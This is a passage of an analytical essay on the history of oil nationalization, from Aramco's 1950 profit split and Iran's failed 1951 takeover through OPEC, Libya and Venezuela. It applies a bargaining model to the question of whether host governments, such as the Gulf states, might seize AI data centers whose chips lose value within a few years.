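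Under the agreement of December 1950, Aramco paid the extra money as a Saudi income tax. American companies can subtract foreign income tax, dollar for dollar, from the tax they owe at home, but can only deduct an ordinary royalty as an expense. Suppose Aramco made a dollar of profit and owed half of it in US tax. If it paid 50 cents of income tax to Saudi Arabia instead, the credit canceled its US tax. The company still kept 50 cents, the king gained 50 cents, and American taxpayers lost 50 cents. The other Arab producers soon received equal splits too. Petrini quotes the oil historian Leonardo Maugeri's estimate that the arrangement cost the US government hundreds of billions of dollars over the following decades.

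Under the equal split, a host government's income depended on the posted price, the price at which a company publicly offered crude oil at the loading port. The large companies sold most of their oil to their own refineries, so there were few open sales from which to calculate profit. They used the posted price instead, and they set it themselves. If they lowered it, the government's income from each barrel fell.

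### Iran, 1951 to 1954

BP was the only oil company in Iran and paid the Iranian government poorly. In 1947 the Iranian parliament ordered the government to renegotiate the concession, and two years later BP offered better terms than any other country in the region then had. A parliamentary oil commission led by Mohammad Mossadegh rejected them in 1950, and by the end of that year Saudi Arabia had its equal split of profits. BP would not improve its offer enough to satisfy parliament. In March 1951 parliament voted unanimously to nationalize the industry, and by May Mossadegh was prime minister.

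Iran could threaten to cut off oil that Western Europe needed. Its wells produced around 660,000 barrels a day in 1950, and BP's refinery at Abadan was among the largest in the world. But BP also owned half of Kuwait's production and a share of Iraq's, and its rivals had plenty of undeveloped oil in Saudi Arabia.

BP's British technicians refused to work for the new National Iranian Oil Company, and the last of them left Abadan in October 1951. Iranian staff kept part of the industry going for the home market, but selling abroad was much harder. BP published notices in the world's major newspapers threatening to sue anyone who bought the oil, and a British court in Aden ruled that a cargo aboard the tanker *Rose Mary* still belonged to the company. The other large companies refused to buy Iranian oil. Howard Page, an Exxon executive, later told senators, "We don't deal with stolen property."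 The Senate subcommittee pointed out that companies with concessions of their own also had good reason not to reward a nationalization.

The large oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and supplied Europe from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait instead. By 1952 Iran was producing only about 20,000 barrels a day, while world output had grown. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told his colleagues that only BP and the other large companies had enough tankers to move Iranian oil in quantity. Smaller companies could not break the boycott on the scale Iran needed.

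Mossadegh's other source of leverage was the Cold War. American officials feared that an economic collapse would bring the communist Tudeh party to power, so in 1951 the Truman administration warned Britain against using force and sent a mediator, Averell Harriman. By late 1952 the administration was asking the American companies to join BP in a new venture, while the Justice Department was investigating those companies before a criminal grand jury. In January 1953 Truman ended the criminal investigation on national security grounds and replaced it with the milder civil case.

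In August 1953 the army, with secret help from the CIA, overthrew Mossadegh after days of street fighting and restored the shah, who had fled the country. Painter and Brew (2023) write in *The Oil Issue in Iran* that the United States and Britain played a key role because they feared losing Iran, and perhaps the whole Middle East, to communism.

Under the oil settlement that followed in 1954, Iran remained the formal owner of the oil, but a consortium of foreign companies ran the industry and sold its output. BP received 40% of the consortium, Shell 14% and the French company CFP 6%. The five large American companies took 8% each, then each gave up one percentage point to let in smaller American firms. Eleven of these firms asked for a total of 36% and had to share 5%. Page agreed when a senator asked him whether including the smaller firms had been "window dressing."

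The consortium also had to find a market for the returning Iranian oil. According to Page's second-hand account, Aramco's owners told the Saudi king that they could not raise his production much for a while, and he agreed in order to prevent chaos in the region. The companies could make room for Iran because they also controlled production in the neighboring countries.

### OPEC, new competitors and the end of spare capacity

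The next shift began during an oil glut. In 1960 a barrel from the Persian Gulf cost about 18 cents to produce and sold for $1.63, so every company and government there wanted to sell more. Between 1954 and 1970 the market price of Saudi Arabia's main crude fell from $1.90 to $1.25, even though world demand was growing fast.

In February 1959 the large companies cut the posted price by 18 cents a barrel. In *The Seven Sisters* (1975), the journalist Anthony Sampson puts the cost to the four main Middle Eastern producers at $132 million a year, about a tenth of their oil taxes. Monroe Rathbone, the head of Exxon, cut the posted price again in August 1960, and other companies followed. The next month officials from Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Baghdad and founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) to defend the price together.

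OPEC did not get the cuts reversed, but the companies did not dare to lower the posted price again, and this changed how they and the governments split the profit. With a posted price of $1.80, a cost of 20 cents and a 50% tax, leaving out royalties, the government gets 80 cents. If the company sells the oil for $1.80, it also keeps 80 cents. If the market price falls to $1.30 and the posted price stays the same, the government still gets 80 cents but the company keeps only 30.

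Between 1960 and 1970, governments' share of the income from the seven large companies' operations in the Eastern Hemisphere grew from 56% to 72%, according to Shell figures that Petrini found in an Italian company archive. The companies' earnings fell from 56.5 cents a barrel to 32.7 cents, while governments' income rose from 70.8 cents to 86 cents. OPEC won a smaller gain in 1964, when the companies agreed to change how they counted royalties for tax. Some of this shift fits Raymond Vernon's model, but falling prices and competition among sellers account for much of it.

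Competition came partly from "independents," the oil companies outside the seven, which began to find and sell oil in the Middle East and North Africa in the mid-1950s. Libya's government deliberately gave many of its concessions to independents. Fuad Kabazi, a former petroleum minister, explained to Sampson's American sources that these companies had few other fields in the Eastern Hemisphere, so they had no reason to leave Libyan oil in the ground. Exxon was still the largest producer there in 1970, but Sampson estimates that the independents produced about half of the country's oil, and Petrini puts their share at nearly 70%.

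The independents gave host governments other bidders for new concessions and more companies to sell the oil. They also weakened the Seven Sisters' control of supply. Exxon could limit its output in one country to protect prices everywhere, but an independent with a single large field earned more by pumping as fast as it could.

Meanwhile, the United States lost its ability to make up for interrupted oil supplies. In the supply crises of 1956 and 1967, American producers could raise output from wells that they normally ran below capacity. American demand grew until those wells had to run at full capacity all the time. According to GAO, domestic oil met 81% of American consumption in 1960 and 75% in 1971, and by mid-1973 the country was importing 35% of its oil. Western Europe and Japan had far fewer wells and depended mostly on the Middle East and North Africa.

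### Libya and the Tehran agreement

In September 1969 army officers led by Muammar Qaddafi overthrew Libya's king. In early 1970 the new government demanded a higher posted price for oil, with back payments to 1965. When the companies refused, the government ordered large cuts in their production. Occidental Petroleum, an American independent, suffered first and most.

The cuts came at a bad time for Europe. The Suez Canal had been closed since the 1967 war, so tankers from the Persian Gulf had to sail around Africa. Then a pipeline that carried Saudi oil to the Mediterranean stopped working. Joseph Palmer, the American ambassador in Tripoli, reported in the declassified *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970) that the loss of the pipeline and Libya's cuts had together removed about a million barrels a day from the sources nearest to Europe. The world had almost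 no spare tankers to bring replacement oil from farther away.

Occidental had no other crude for its European refineries. In July its chief executive, Armand Hammer, asked Kenneth Jamieson, the chairman of Exxon, to supply oil at cost so that Occidental could keep resisting Libya. Jamieson offered it only at the price Exxon charged outsiders. Occidental accepted Libya's terms on September 4, and other independents soon followed.

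BP and Shell wanted to hold out against Libya, "at whatever cost locally," because they feared every other host government would copy it. The US State Department discouraged them. Its officials thought that if Libya stopped exports, European governments might buy from it directly, and might even take over the companies' refineries if the companies refused to process the oil. Peter Flanigan, an adviser to President Nixon, noted that higher oil prices would hurt Europe and Japan more than the United States. A review of the declassified records, published on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, concludes that such thinking was probably not official policy and that fear of economic chaos mattered more.

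Shell was the last company to accept Libya's terms, on October 16, 1970. The posted price rose by 30 cents a barrel, and the tax rate rose from 50% to between 54% and 58%, depending on the company. The companies had agreed to the higher rates to spread out the back payments, but other governments saw that 50% was no longer the limit. The Gulf states had obtained 55% by the end of the year, and Venezuela raised its rate to 60%. In January 1971 Libyan officials asked for more, because the other producers now had what Libya had won in September.

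The companies tried to end this leapfrogging by negotiating with all the OPEC countries at once. The Justice Department exempted them from antitrust law so they could do this, and they agreed to share oil with any company whose Libyan production was shut down, protection Hammer had lacked the previous summer. But the shah of Iran and Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, wanted separate talks for the Gulf. They assured an American envoy, John Irwin, that if the Gulf negotiated separately, its states would keep to a five-year deal whatever Libya later received. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, James Akins, a department official, told oil executives on January 23 that talks with all of OPEC would produce only the most extreme demands. The companies gave up their plan.

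The Gulf states set deadlines and threatened to stop exports, and the companies had no comparable threat to make. For Iran's main light crude, OPEC had originally asked for an increase of 54 cents a barrel, and the companies had offered 15. The Tehran agreement of February 14, 1971, gave Iran almost 49 cents, by Petrini's figures, and confirmed the 55% tax rate.

Libya negotiated next. In a 1971 memo to Nixon, *International Oil Situation*, Kissinger reported that Libyan officials wanted a much higher posted price, a bonus payment and a promise that the companies would reinvest part of their profits locally. Algeria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia joined Libya in threatening to cut off oil, although Saudi Arabia and Iraq had just given assurances in Tehran that they would not. The Tripoli agreement of April 2 raised the Mediterranean posted price from $2.55 to $3.45 a barrel, according to Historydraft's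 *1973 oil crisis*.

Historians disagree about how much choice the companies had. Petrini counts Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* (1991), the best-known history of the industry, among the works that portray them as weak by then, with little support from consumers or their own governments. Others have described the price rises as a plot between the companies and Washington. Petrini finds no documents to support a plot, and Kissinger complained in 1973 that the oil companies were "politically irresponsible and, in fact, idiots." But Petrini thinks the companies stopped fighting once they saw they could pass the cost on. Shell's chairman, David Barran, had said in 1968 that his company could live with pressure from producing governments if it remained free to raise its own prices.

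These explanations are more compatible than they may seem. The companies would have resisted a higher tax in 1960, when a glut made it hard to charge customers more. By 1971 buyers would pay more, and the companies stood to lose more from a long shutdown than from a higher tax.

### From higher taxes to ownership

Once host governments had won higher payments, they turned to ownership. In February 1971 Algeria's government took 51% of the French oil companies that had stayed there after independence. In December Libya nationalized BP's holdings in retaliation for British policy in the Persian Gulf. The other companies still had their sharing agreement, but it did not get BP its fields back. The State Department tried to keep most of the documents about the agreement secret, because publishing them would have given Libya an opening to attack the companies.

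In Iraq the quarrel was much older. In 1961 the government took back almost all the land where the Iraq Petroleum Company was not yet producing, partly because the company's owners had been slow to develop it. The owners had oil elsewhere and kept Iraqi output below what the government wanted. In June 1972 Iraq nationalized the company's main fields in the north. By then the Soviet Union was helping Iraq develop a field of its own. Iraq also offered favorable treatment to one of the owners, France's CFP, so the owners did not stay united. The State Department could do little, since Iraq had broken off diplomatic relations with Washington in 1967.

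Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, proposed a gentler approach called participation, in which host governments would gradually buy into the producing companies. The companies first called the idea confiscatory. Yamani warned that if they refused to negotiate, the governments would impose participation by law. On March 10, 1972, Aramco's owners accepted the principle of a 20% state share. The final agreement, in December, gave Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar 25% at once, rising to 51% by 1983. GAO noted that these governments could gain control by paying for their shares entirely out of the oil income the shares brought them.

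The schedule did not last. In March 1973 Iran's shah announced that he was ending the consortium's contract six years early, according to EBSCO's *Iran Announces Nationalization of Foreign Oil Interests*. During 1973 Libya took all of one American company's holdings and 51% of several others'. A Gulf government that waited ten years for a controlling share would look foolish at home, because Libya had won one at once.

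In October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel. The six Gulf members of OPEC stopped negotiating with the companies and raised the posted price themselves, by about 66%. One company's spokesman estimated that payments to Gulf governments would rise from about $1.75 a barrel to $3.00. The Gulf states had taken over the power to set the posted price, which the Seven Sisters had held for decades. In December they more than doubled it.

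The Arab producers also stopped exports to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries that supported Israel, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* describes, and they cut total production. The companies got around the ban on exports to the Netherlands by trebling deliveries there from Nigeria and doubling those from Iran, so the Dutch were no worse off than other buyers, according to Sampson. Rerouting could not make up for the production cuts, which left everyone with less oil and drove up the price. The companies no longer controlled how much oil was produced, though they still decided where much of it went.

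Producer states took full ownership soon afterwards. Kuwait's parliament had objected that the participation agreement was too weak, and the government took 60% of the Kuwait Oil Company in 1974 and the rest in 1975. Venezuela nationalized its industry on January 1, 1976, with compensation of about $1 billion. Most of the concessions there would have expired in 1983, and the companies had already cut back their investment. Saudi Arabia raised its share of Aramco to 60% in 1974 and completed its purchase in 1980.

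These takeovers were much less hostile than Iran's in 1951. Aramco's former owners kept providing staff and technical help and bought most of the oil. The Gulf governments wanted the companies' skills and customers, and the companies wanted the crude. By then a takeover mainly changed who kept the rent and who decided how much to produce.

### Why Iran failed in 1951 and Libya succeeded in 1970

Mossadegh and Qaddafi faced several of the same companies, and in both countries the companies had assets they could not remove. Nearly everything else that affected bargaining was different.

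| | Iran, 1951 | Libya, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government demanded | Ownership of the whole industry | A higher posted price and back payments |
| Who produced the oil | BP alone | Many companies, with independents producing at least half |
| What those companies had elsewhere | BP had oil in Kuwait and Iraq | Occidental had almost no other crude |
| Replacement oil | Plentiful in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Scarce, with few spare tankers to carry it |
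| Who could sell the country's oil | Companies that joined the boycott | The companies already there |
| The government's savings | Little to live on without oil exports | A large reserve of past oil income |
| Home states | Britain backed the boycott, and London and Washington helped remove the prime minister | Washington discouraged a confrontation |

The most important difference between Iran and Libya was probably whether other producers could replace their oil. The boycott of Iran did little harm to the companies' customers because other wells filled the gap. In 1970 Libya was producing more than three million barrels a day close to Europe, and the loss of one million had already strained the tanker fleet. Palmer gave this as the first reason that Libya's threat was believable, followed by the country's savings and the large, varied group of companies working there. If the Libyan government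 had faced only Exxon, the company could have held out.

How much a state demanded also mattered. After Iran nationalized its oil, its φ, the fraction of the rent it could earn by running the industry itself, fell almost to zero because few people would buy the oil, even though the wells and refinery were intact. Libya avoided this problem by leaving its wells with companies that already had customers. It threatened to stop production, which a government can do without engineers, tankers or buyers. Libya could afford a stoppage because it could sell the oil later and would mainly lose income in the meantime, whereas Occidental had refineries to supply.

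A host that can halt an asset with little loss to itself may therefore get a larger share than the earlier calculation suggests, even if it can never run the asset.

The two countries differ in seven ways, so comparing them cannot show which differences mattered, but other cases help. Iraq demanded ownership in 1972 and kept what it took, so a government could demand ownership and succeed when the oil market was tight and the government had other help. Mexico kept the industry it took over in 1938 despite a boycott and a glut of oil. It could use much of the oil at home, and Washington had strong reasons not to punish it. Iran had neither advantage, because its economy could not absorb its output and its dispute became part of the Cold War.

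Governments also learned from one another. As Palmer wrote in December 1970, most senior oil executives remembered Mossadegh's failure as one of the main events of their careers, while many of the officials then making oil policy in producing countries had not witnessed it. He expected these officials to be guided by Libya's example instead. Ten weeks later the Gulf states signed the Tehran agreement.

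## Which states nationalized oil and what they gained

*Power Grabs and Crude Decisions*, by the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi at Harvard, reports that more than a quarter of the major oil-producing countries nationalized their industries between 1968 and 1978. Others did so decades earlier, in the 1990s or not at all. Researchers have compared these countries to learn why governments nationalized and whether they benefited.

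### What made a takeover more likely

Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, tested whether governments copied one another in nationalizing oil. A government could not know beforehand whether the companies could still punish a takeover, so it learned from countries that had tried. The companies had shut Mexico and Iran out of export markets, which deterred other governments. The North African takeovers of 1971 showed that this punishment no longer worked. Kobrin's data were consistent with this account, but imitation is hard to separate from a common cause. These governments were all selling into the same tightening market and might have nationalized at about the same time without any example to follow.

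Oil prices explain much of the timing of nationalizations. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) studied the years from 1960 to 2006 and found nationalization more likely when oil was expensive and political institutions were weak. An earlier version, which they summarized in VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, covered 73 expropriations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most happened in the 1970s, and they almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The analysis used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times, so permanent differences such as geography cannot account for the result.

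When the oil price jumps, a government could raise its taxes and leave an efficient company in charge. The economists, much like Thomas and Worrall, explain seizure by the lack of an outside court that could hold the government to such a deal.

A boom can make seizure the better choice for the host. Suppose, in the notation of the earlier calculation, that the host can run a seized asset perfectly well for one year, after which it is worthless (φ = 1, d = 0). Retaliation costs nothing, and δ is 0.9. With a rent of $100 million every year, a 15% share has a present value of $150 million, more than the $100 million from seizure. If the rent triples for one year, seizure brings $300 million and the 15% share is worth only $180 million. The host would do as well by cooperating only if its share that year rose to 55%. Many real contracts made no allowance for price changes, so companies kept most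 of the gain from a boom.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, estimated the size of these effects in 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. He used a Bayesian logistic regression, which combines data with prior assumptions, to estimate the probability that a state would create an oil company in which it held a majority. That probability was about 1% in an ordinary year. He based the prior assumptions partly on interviews with experts.

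| Change | Estimated probability of nationalization in a given year |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from its average to three standard deviations above it | From about 1% to 4% |
| Country joins OPEC | From 1% to just under 5% |
| Country moves from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to less than 1% |

A country with a 1% chance of nationalizing every year has about a 10% chance of doing so within a decade, and at 4% a year the chance is about a third. Mahdavi also found that countries were more likely to nationalize just after others had, especially neighbors, though the effect faded within a few years.

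After the price rise of 1973 and 1974, Mahdavi's estimate of the chance of nationalization rose from 35% to 62% for Qatar and from 9% to 34% for Gabon. His model did less well for the United States, which it gave a 10% chance in 1974, and for Iran, which nationalized in 1951 when oil was cheap. Mahdavi attributes Iran's decision to an unfair split of profits. Britain had received a larger share than Iran for twenty years, while Saudi Arabia and the United States had split profits almost equally over the same period.

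Mahdavi acknowledges that his design doesn't support strong causal conclusions, and some of his measures are rough. He uses OPEC membership to represent resentment of the companies, but governments that already resented the companies founded OPEC, so joining may have been a result of resentment. A state company can also be founded years before a seizure, as in Iraq, which set up its national company in 1964 and nationalized the main northern fields in 1972. The model has no measure of how much money the companies had sunk in each country, which is central to the obsolescing bargain. Its closest substitute is the number of years since the country first produced oil.

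### Owning the oil and running the wells

A state can own its oil without running the wells. In a post for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, Mahdavi sorts national oil companies by what they do. The Saudi and Kuwaiti companies run their own fields and pay outside firms fees for particular tasks. The Angolan and Kazakh companies take part in production but leave most fields to companies such as ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron. The national companies of Nigeria and Brunei mainly supervise foreign producers, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's does little except collect taxes and royalties.

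*On the State's Choice of Oil Company*, a Stanford paper, argues that risk affects whether a state uses its own oil company or a private one. A government has a reason to let a private company drill first in an unexplored area, because drilling there itself would mean gambling public money. State companies that produced oil at home accounted for 76% of their countries' total production, according to the National Oil Company Database, which covers 71 companies from 2011 to 2017.

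Mahdavi's book *Power Grab* (2020) argues that leaders take over the wells when they fear losing office soon, because controlling production is the fastest way to get revenue. Leaders who feel secure can wait for revenue, so they prefer to leave the wells with companies that will keep output up for longer. The shah of Iran agreed in 1971 not to nationalize, then learned that the companies had offered his Arab neighbors better terms. By 1973 he felt less secure, and he took over the consortium's operations.

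In *Book Review Roundtable*, Bauerle Danzman suggests another explanation for this pattern, that companies may refuse better terms to a weak leader because they expect him to fall, leaving seizure as his only way to get more. John Duffield, another reviewer, objects that Mahdavi's statistics measure a leader's insecurity by the age of the regime, and by that measure the shah should have felt fairly safe. In Iraq, a series of unstable governments left production to the companies, and the more stable Baathist government took it over.

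States that took over their oil wells still had to find buyers. Iraqi staff were already doing almost all the work in Iraq's northern fields when the state took them, but American officials wrote in *Documents on Iran and Iraq, 1969–1972* that Iraq's most serious problem would be finding customers, since the former owners controlled a large share of the world market. According to EBSCO, Iran's 1973 takeover turned the foreign companies from producers of its oil into buyers. In 1976 the companies retaliated against Iran by blocking its sales on the open market. Duffield thinks this largely canceled the shah's control, even though Iran still set production and prices. Saudi Arabia avoided the problem by selling most of its oil to Aramco's former owners.

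### Revenue, output and two state companies

According to Mahdavi's (2020) book chapter *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, nationalization raised the state's share of oil revenue and made leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. He told ISEP that state companies that run production bring in more revenue than any other arrangement, because a private company can leave if taxes rise too far and may exaggerate its costs to reduce its taxable profit. A government can force its own company to show its accounts.

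The evidence on output is less consistent. Other researchers have found that state companies are less efficient and produce less over time, so a government may get a larger share of a smaller income. But Mahdavi's dissertation, *The Politics of Oil Nationalizations*, found that certain types of state company raised both production and revenue compared with periods without state intervention.

Governments tended to nationalize oil when prices were high, so simply comparing revenue before and after a takeover would attribute to the takeover gains that came from the price. For Iran, *Power Grab* avoids this problem by using BP's revenue projections to estimate what the government would have earned without the shah's takeover.

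Where taxes were already high, nationalization could add little to a government's share of oil profits. The Venezuelan government took about half of oil profits from 1943 to 1958 and 94% in 1974, shortly before it nationalized the industry, according to *Comment to "Oil Production in Latin America"* (2008). Ownership could therefore raise its share by at most six percentage points.

Saudi Aramco and Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), both state-owned, later diverged widely. Aramco kept its American staff while Saudis learned to manage the company. Its first Saudi president took office in 1984, and for most of the 2010s Saudi Arabia produced around 10 million barrels a day.

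PDVSA also ran well for about two decades, and Venezuela produced more than 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s. In 2002 and 2003, strikers tried to force out President Hugo Chávez. His government dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, then spent much of the company's income on social programs instead of wells. Output was already falling when American sanctions cut off loans and customers from 2017, and by 2020 it was about half a million barrels a day.

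It is hard to say how much of that fall came from the dismissals, the lack of investment or the sanctions. State ownership alone cannot explain it, because Aramco was state-owned too. "A national oil company's first objective is not profit," Mahdavi said in UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, adding that even the best national oil companies cannot match private multinationals at the most demanding work.

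### Why outright seizure became rare

Expropriations across all industries had peaked before 1980, and Kobrin expected the decline to continue. Minor (1994) collected data for 1980 to 1992 and found that it did. He did not expect a revival soon, because many developing countries now protected foreign investors by law and many were selling their state companies. In oil, prices had also fallen, and the largest exporters had little foreign property left to take.

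The risk of seizure still affects what companies do. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied all the large oil companies' assets that began producing between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. They also extended their data back to 1960, when the threat of military force still made expropriation impractical, and argue from the change between the two periods that weak institutions caused the delay. Their finding fits the Thomas and Worrall contract, in which the company postpones payments so that the host has something to lose by seizing the asset. Weak protection of investors can therefore delay a country's investment and tax revenue even if the country never seizes anything.

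When oil prices climbed again in the 2000s, governments mostly took control without expelling the companies. Bolivia's vice president, Álvaro García Linera, described "21st century-style nationalization," in which foreign companies could still earn profits but never again own the oil and gas. Shell had to sell a majority of Russia's Sakhalin-2 project to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom in December 2006, after an environmental agency threatened its license. Kazakhstan also cited environmental violations when it suspended the Italian company Eni's work on the Kashagan field in 2007.

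Kenya and Ghana have used what the industry calls back-in participation. Once a company finds oil, the state pays off some of the costs and receives a share of the production. The state takes no risk on dry wells, and the company keeps operating the field. Mahdavi calls this indirect expropriation and notes that its legal status in international courts is uncertain.

### Venezuela since 2007

In 2007 the Chávez government required foreign companies to give PDVSA majority control of their heavy-oil projects. Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron accepted smaller stakes. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and in June they had to abandon investments worth billions of dollars.

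Exxon and ConocoPhillips each took Venezuela to arbitration at a World Bank center under an investment treaty. The center awarded Exxon $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee canceled most of that in 2017. ConocoPhillips won about $8.7 billion in 2019, and a committee upheld its award in January 2025. By then Venezuela had paid only a small part of what it owed the company. An award raises C, the host's cost of retaliation, only to the extent that the investor can collect it.

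In January 2026 US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. About a week later, President Trump signed an executive order that blocks courts from attaching Venezuelan oil money in US Treasury accounts (Business Today, *Trump signs order blocking legal claims on Venezuelan oil revenue*, 2026). The order also centralizes American control over any transfer of the money (Mayer Brown, *New Executive Order Shields Venezuelan Oil Revenue in US Government Custody*, 2026). ConocoPhillips therefore can't collect its award from these accounts, although it is an American company. The White House's *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* justifies the order on the grounds that creditors' claims would harm national security and foreign policy.

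The United States also decides who may produce Venezuelan oil. By August, Chevron was producing about 280,000 barrels a day under an American license, and BP, Eni, Shell and Repsol were following (Martinez, *Chevron Boosts Venezuela Oil to 280,000 Barrels Daily*, 2026). Venezuela exported 786,000 barrels a day to the United States in July, the most in seven years (Fernández, *Venezuela's Oil Exports to the US Hit a Seven-Year High*, 2026). Chevron plans to invest $7 billion and expects its ventures to produce 600,000 barrels a day by 2031 (The Rio Times, *Chevron Targets 300,000 Barrels in Venezuela*, 2026).

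On November 9 Exxon signed a non-binding memorandum with PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. Mendoza (2026), in *Exxon Signs Preliminary Venezuela Oil Pact*, calls it Exxon's first formal step toward returning to the country in nearly two decades. Later that month Venezuela's acting president said PDVSA had signed 84 oil and gas deals, but output was still only about 1.2 million barrels a day (Silva Santos 2026, *Venezuela Says It Has Signed 84 Oil Deals*).

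Exxon's return supports Thomas and Worrall's doubt that an investor will stay away forever after a seizure. But it stayed away for almost twenty years and came back only after its home state had removed the host country's president and taken control of that country's oil revenue.

### Which findings could apply to short-lived assets

Exxon could return after two decades because the oil was still in the ground, whereas the AI chips in a data center would have lost nearly all their value long before then.

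Some of the findings have little to do with geology. Governments learn from one another's bargains in any industry where they can find out the terms, and a leader with few checks on his power can break a contract for a data center as easily as one for an oil field. The delay that Paltseva and colleagues measured could do more harm with chips, because two years is a large part of a chip's working life.

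The price effect could also apply to AI, but only if the host government can run the seized asset immediately. In the one-year example above, the whole gain comes from a single boom year, so a government that spent that year looking for engineers or customers would gain nothing.

The revenue findings depend much more on the particular features of oil. Oil rent comes largely from the deposit, which stays when the company leaves, and oil can sell for decades with only gradual changes in extraction methods. This allowed PDVSA to keep exporting for years after it lost thousands of skilled workers. A state company could also hire contractors for the hardest tasks, because by the 1970s many firms sold drilling and well services to any buyer.

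These studies also provide little evidence about governments taking over their own countries' firms. Guriev and colleagues counted only expropriations of foreign-owned companies. Mahdavi's sample includes the United States, but the US never nationalized its oil.

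## Data centers: what a host government can seize and keep running

An oil field keeps most of its value when it changes hands, but most of a data center's value is in chips that age within a few years. Although the land, the building and the power connection can last for decades, a government that takes over a data center has to keep replacing the chips. Almost no host government can make them, so what it gains from a seizure depends on whether anyone will sell it the next generation.

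### What a gigawatt costs and how long it lasts

Builders measure data centers by the electricity they draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for land, construction, and electrical and cooling systems. Cooling also uses electricity, so a site that draws one gigawatt in total holds fewer servers and costs closer to $30 billion.

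Newer estimates are higher and change quickly. In June 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a site filled with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, would cost $47.3 billion per gigawatt, about $32.3 billion for racks of chips and $15 billion for everything else, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* By October Bernstein had cut its estimate for one rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it expected memory to cost less. Its new range was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, with Nvidia's system at the top and a chip that OpenAI designed for itself near the bottom, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026).

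Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the purchase price in both Epoch AI's estimate and Bernstein's June estimate. Its share of the yearly cost is larger because firms have to replace it so soon. Epoch AI has since modeled the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site by spreading each purchase over its working life and adding a return for investors. In that model, each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar spent on buildings costs 13 cents. Applied to the $30 billion and $14 billion above, these rates put computing equipment at about four-fifths of the yearly cost of owning the site.

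In the model, the whole site costs about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity affects the cost much less. Bernstein estimated that power would cost $1.3 billion a year, even at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $7.9 billion for depreciation.

Chips lose value mostly because better ones appear. According to Bernstein, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much computing as a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. A site with a fixed supply of electricity gives up a lot of income if it keeps running the old racks. Older chips lose value more slowly when new ones are hard to get, as they are in 2026, because customers will still pay for them.

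### The calculation for short-lived chips

The earlier calculation found the smallest share of the rent, s, that keeps a host cooperating:

s ≥ (1−δ)[φ/(1−δd) − C/R].

The base case assumed that the host discounted next year's money by 10% (δ = 0.9), could earn half as much from the asset as the firm could (φ = 0.5), and would lose one year's rent to retaliation (C = R). It also assumed that the asset kept all its earning power (d = 1). With these values, the answer was 40%.

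For a data center, R is the yearly income left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, but before paying for chips. This matches the oil example, where the rent on a barrel included the money the company needed to recover its drilling costs.

Suppose now that the chips lose 30% of their earning power each year, so d = 0.7, and that nobody will sell the host any more. After three years the seized chips earn about a third of what they first earned, and after five years about a sixth. The condition becomes

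s ≥ 0.1 × (0.5/0.37 − 1) ≈ 0.035.

With a rent of $100 million a year, the seized site would bring the host $50 million in the first year, $35 million in the second and $24.5 million in the third. All the payments together are worth about $135 million today, compared with $500 million for the oil field. Retaliation would cost the host $100 million, leaving a gain of $35 million. A 3.5% share of the firm's rent is worth the same, and most hosts already get more than that.

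| Situation | Smallest share that keeps the host cooperating |
|---|---|
| Lasting asset, such as an oil field | 40% |
| Chips without replacements (d = 0.7) | 3.5% |
| Chips that age more slowly because of a shortage (d = 0.85) | 11% |
| Chips without replacements, no retaliation | 14% |
| Chips without replacements, host runs them as well as the firm (φ = 1) | 17% |
| Host can replace the chips, leaving out their price | 40% |
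| Host can replace the chips, which costs 30% of R each year | 10% |

The last two rows need some explanation. If the host can keep buying chips after the seizure, the site's earning power no longer declines, so d returns to 1 and the threshold returns to 40%. But the host has to pay for those chips. If they cost 30% of R each year, a host that earns half as much as the firm clears 20% of R instead of 50%. If they cost more than half of R, it loses money on every new chip and would do better to let the site run down. Steady supply therefore makes seizure tempting again mainly for a host that can use the chips nearly as well as the firm, or that has other money to spend on them.

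A government with a steady supply of chips also has less reason to seize anything, because it can put the chips it buys in its own buildings. Seizure would probably end that supply, because Washington could refuse licenses to a government that had taken American property. Washington's licensing decisions can move a host from one row of the table to another.

Without American chips, the building and power connection would keep their value only if another supplier could fill the racks. China is the obvious alternative, but Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that export controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips Chinese firms can make.

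### The Gulf deals and their conditions

The Gulf states are the best place to test this because their governments have the money and energy for very large data centers but no chips of their own. Just before President Trump visited the region in May 2025, his administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy.

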